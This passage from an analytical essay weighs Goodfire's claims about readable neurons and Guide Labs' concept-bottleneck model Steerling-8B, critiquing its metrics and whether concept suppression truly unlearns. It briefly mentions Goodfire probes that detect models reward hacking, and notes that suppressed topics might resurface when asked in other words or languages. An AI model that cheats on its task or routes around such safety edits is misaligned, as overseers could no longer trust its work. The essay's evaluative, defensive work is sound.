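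### Objections and Goodfire's interests

Cammarata's essay drew both excitement and scepticism. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays three objections from MIT Technology Review, all of which predate the November study.

Chris Potts, of Stanford University, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair in October, when the essay's evidence on language models was a preliminary audit and Cammarata himself had called it a working hypothesis. The November study has since provided measurements. The second criticism still applies, because it is hard to explain how hundreds of thousands of activations combine even when each has a label.

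Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His estimate could be right even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, just as someone could know every word in a foreign dictionary and still not follow an argument in that language. Hilton's and Cammarata's percentages both depend on what counts as understanding, so they can't be compared directly.

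Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, helps explain why. In it, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve practical problems directly. Better units of analysis would help with such problems, but clearer neurons alone wouldn't show that complete reverse-engineering is feasible.

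Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the news is not a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This concession is important because Hilton's and Potts's objections are mainly about combinations.

No one has answered testingthewaters's earlier question about which texts Goodfire used. The blogger also noted that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to companies' private models with unpublished architectures. Goodfire has not replied in the comments on either the blogger's post or inneratom-ai's. inneratom-ai says its next study will test the 90% claim by labelling neurons.

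Goodfire has commercial reasons to want people to believe the essay. It sells an interpretability product, Silico. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A persuasive case for readable neurons could therefore raise Goodfire's value.

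Goodfire's products, however, have not depended on that case. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an earlier product that used the kind of learned features Cammarata now considers unnecessary. The company had deprecated that product's demonstration interface and API by February 2026. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task. Probes don't require single neurons to be readable, so customers should judge them by how much cheating they catch.

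### How Guide Labs sends predictions through concepts

Guide Labs thinks that reading an already trained model is the wrong approach and compares it to "reading tea leaves", because ordinary training doesn't constrain how a model organises its knowledge. The company cites an experiment in which 15 methods of highlighting important pixels gave plausible results even though the last layer of the image model was random. It also writes that random autoencoders match trained ones. That overstates the result of Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders did worse when the random directions were completely fixed.

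Guide Labs' alternative is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. In June 2026 the company opened Clarity, a chat service based on the model, to invited users. Clarity displays the concepts behind each chunk of an answer and lets the user amplify or suppress them.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain the design. An ordinary transformer processes the text and produces a final vector h for each token. Normally the last matrix would turn h directly into scores for the possible tokens. Guide Labs inserts a concept module between them, which works as follows:

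1. One small network estimates how strongly each named concept is present, as a number from 0 to 1. The names, such as "legal" or "apology", come from labels on the training text.
2. Another small network does the same for unnamed concepts, which are typically much more numerous.
3. Each concept has a learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by its concept's strength and adds up the results.
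4. The last matrix turns this sum, instead of h, into scores for the possible tokens.

Every score is therefore an exact sum of contributions from concepts:

contribution of concept i to token y = wᵢ × (vᵢ · o_y)

Here wᵢ is the strength of the concept, vᵢ is its vector, and o_y is the token's vector in the last matrix. If "Wildlife" contributes 2 points to the score for "lion", setting its strength to zero removes exactly those 2 points. With a sparse autoencoder, the same calculation may not be exact, because the autoencoder only approximates the model's activations.

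The guarantee covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still computes h, and the concept module doesn't explain how. The network that estimates the named concepts is much like a probe on the final layer, except that the output depends on it. To explain why a concept is active, Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients, a form of input attribution. A user may learn that "Cardiology" made the model recommend a drug, and that the word "chest" contributed to "Cardiology", without learning how the model ruled out other causes of chest pain.

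### The "fixed tax"

Guide Labs says this readability reduces performance only slightly. Ismail and colleagues trained models that predict the next token and models that fill in masked tokens, each in three sizes. At each size, they compared a model with the concept module to one without it, using the same transformer design and data. Average accuracy on five standard multiple-choice tests was nearly the same. When they plotted loss against training compute on logarithmic scales, the two lines were almost parallel, with the concept models slightly worse. They call this small, constant difference a "fixed tax".

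This was a fair comparison and the result is encouraging, but three sizes are few for drawing a trend, and closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. If loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, making up a 1% penalty would take 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, times as much compute. Guide Labs should therefore state the penalty in compute as well as in accuracy. Its claim that Steerling-8B performs "within range" of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times more data is weaker evidence, because those models differ in other ways too.

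The training method suggests why the cost is small. It teaches the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out:

target for the unnamed part = h − (the sum of the vectors of the concepts in the labels)

If the named part matches the labels and the unnamed part matches its target, the two add up to h, the vector an ordinary model would have used. The module then loses nothing, however little the named concepts contribute. So the good performance shows that a language model can work with named concepts plus a large remainder, but not that it can work with named concepts alone.

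### How much the named concepts contribute

Because the contributions add up exactly, anyone with the model's weights can measure the named share. It matters which total they divide by. Suppose the model has to choose between "lion" and "tiger":

| Source | Points for "lion" | Points for "tiger" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wildlife" (named) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Africa" (named) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.0 | 1.0 |
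| Total | 6.0 | 3.2 |

The named concepts supply half of the score for "lion". But the choice of "lion" depends on its lead of 2.8 points over "tiger", and the named concepts supply only 0.8 of those points, or 29%. A company could truthfully report that named concepts supply 50% of the score, even though concepts without names supply most of the lead that decides the choice.

Contributions can also cancel each other out, so a tester should check the result by intervening on the model. The tester can replace all the unnamed concepts with their average values and measure the rise in loss to see how much the prediction depends on them. Doing the same to the named concepts shows whether they affect the answer or are only correlated with it. The tester should report results for difficult questions separately, since the named concepts might explain an answer's topic better than its correctness.

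Ismail and colleagues report four other measures, and say that all of them hold up or improve as the models grow.

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Named concepts match the labels on passages of text | Whether the concept is active at the right words |
| Token control | A concept favours a few particular words | Whether it is more than a short word list |
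| Independence | The named and remaining parts vary separately | How much each part contributes |
| Probing gap | Named concepts reveal the labels better than the remainder does | Whether the remainder reveals them too |

The first limitation is that each training label covers a whole chunk of text, not individual tokens. Training combines the concept's strengths at each token into one probability for the chunk. If a chunk has three tokens with strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%. The model could therefore satisfy an "apology" label by activating the concept at a comma instead of at "sorry".

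A model can have a respectable probing gap even when the remainder still contains much of the information about a concept. If a classifier detects the concept with an AUROC of 0.95 from the named part and 0.85 from the remainder, the gap is 0.10, but 0.85 is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The four tests are also Guide Labs' own, and none measures what share of a prediction comes from the named concepts.

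### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept leaks when its strength carries information not covered by its name. This is possible in Guide Labs' design because strengths can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, the strength of "medical" might be 0.91 for texts about adults and 0.97 for texts about children. One such difference has little effect, because it only lengthens or shortens a fixed vector. But tiny differences in hundreds of concepts could add up to a large change in the output, and a user looking at a list of the strongest concepts would notice nothing odd.

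A tester could check for this in two ways. The first is to round the strength of every named concept to 0 or 1 and see whether the model gets worse. A large drop in performance would mean that the model relies on more than whether each concept is present, although some of this may be legitimate, since a text can be slightly or strongly polite. The second is to collect texts with identical concept labels, half of them about children, and train a probe to tell the halves apart using only the strengths of the named concepts. If the probe succeeds, those strengths carry information that is not in the labels.

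Information can also leak the other way, so that unnamed concepts carry what a named concept is supposed to represent. Guide Labs discourages this with a training penalty on the covariance between the named and unnamed parts, but covariance detects only linear relationships. Suppose the named part carries a number x that is equally often −1, 0 or 1, and the unnamed part carries x². Their covariance is zero, even though x² always reveals whether x is zero. Ismail and colleagues report a measure of independence, HSIC, that can detect such nonlinear relationships. They say that independence by this measure improves in larger models. That trend is reassuring, but a customer can't tell from it whether the unnamed part still carries enough information to make an edit to a named concept fail.

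### Whether the edits match their labels

In one demonstration of Clarity, a user asks about African fauna and amplifies the concept "Marine Sea Life", and the model writes about fish. Guide Labs concedes that changing the prompt can often do the same. This is consistent with AxBench, where prompting beat all the other steering methods. The company places more emphasis on suppressing concepts, which could block content even when the prompt asks for it.

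In Guide Labs' example, a chatbot described a computer scientist as a man by default. After the user suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. Guide Labs concludes that one "can be more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process".

The example doesn't support this. The label "Person-Role Nouns" doesn't refer to gender, and if it is accurate, suppressing that concept could also make the model avoid words such as "engineer" and "manager", which a hiring tool needs. A gender-neutral description also doesn't show that the model decides fairly. A proper test would give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and compare its ratings before and after the edit. The tester should also suppress an unrelated concept by the same amount as a control, and check that the edit leaves the model's other answers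 unchanged.

Ismail and colleagues describe concept suppression as a way "to unlearn undesirable behaviors". Setting a concept to zero removes its direct contribution to the next token, but the transformer's weights don't change and the unnamed concepts remain active. A tester could suppress a dangerous topic and then ask about it in other words, in another language or over several messages. If the information comes back, the edit only hid it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on other models appeared to do the same.

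For each chunk of an answer, Clarity also shows the training passages most similar to that chunk. Guide Labs describes this as tracing the output to its source, but a passage can resemble an answer without having influenced it. The passages may still help a user check a fact.
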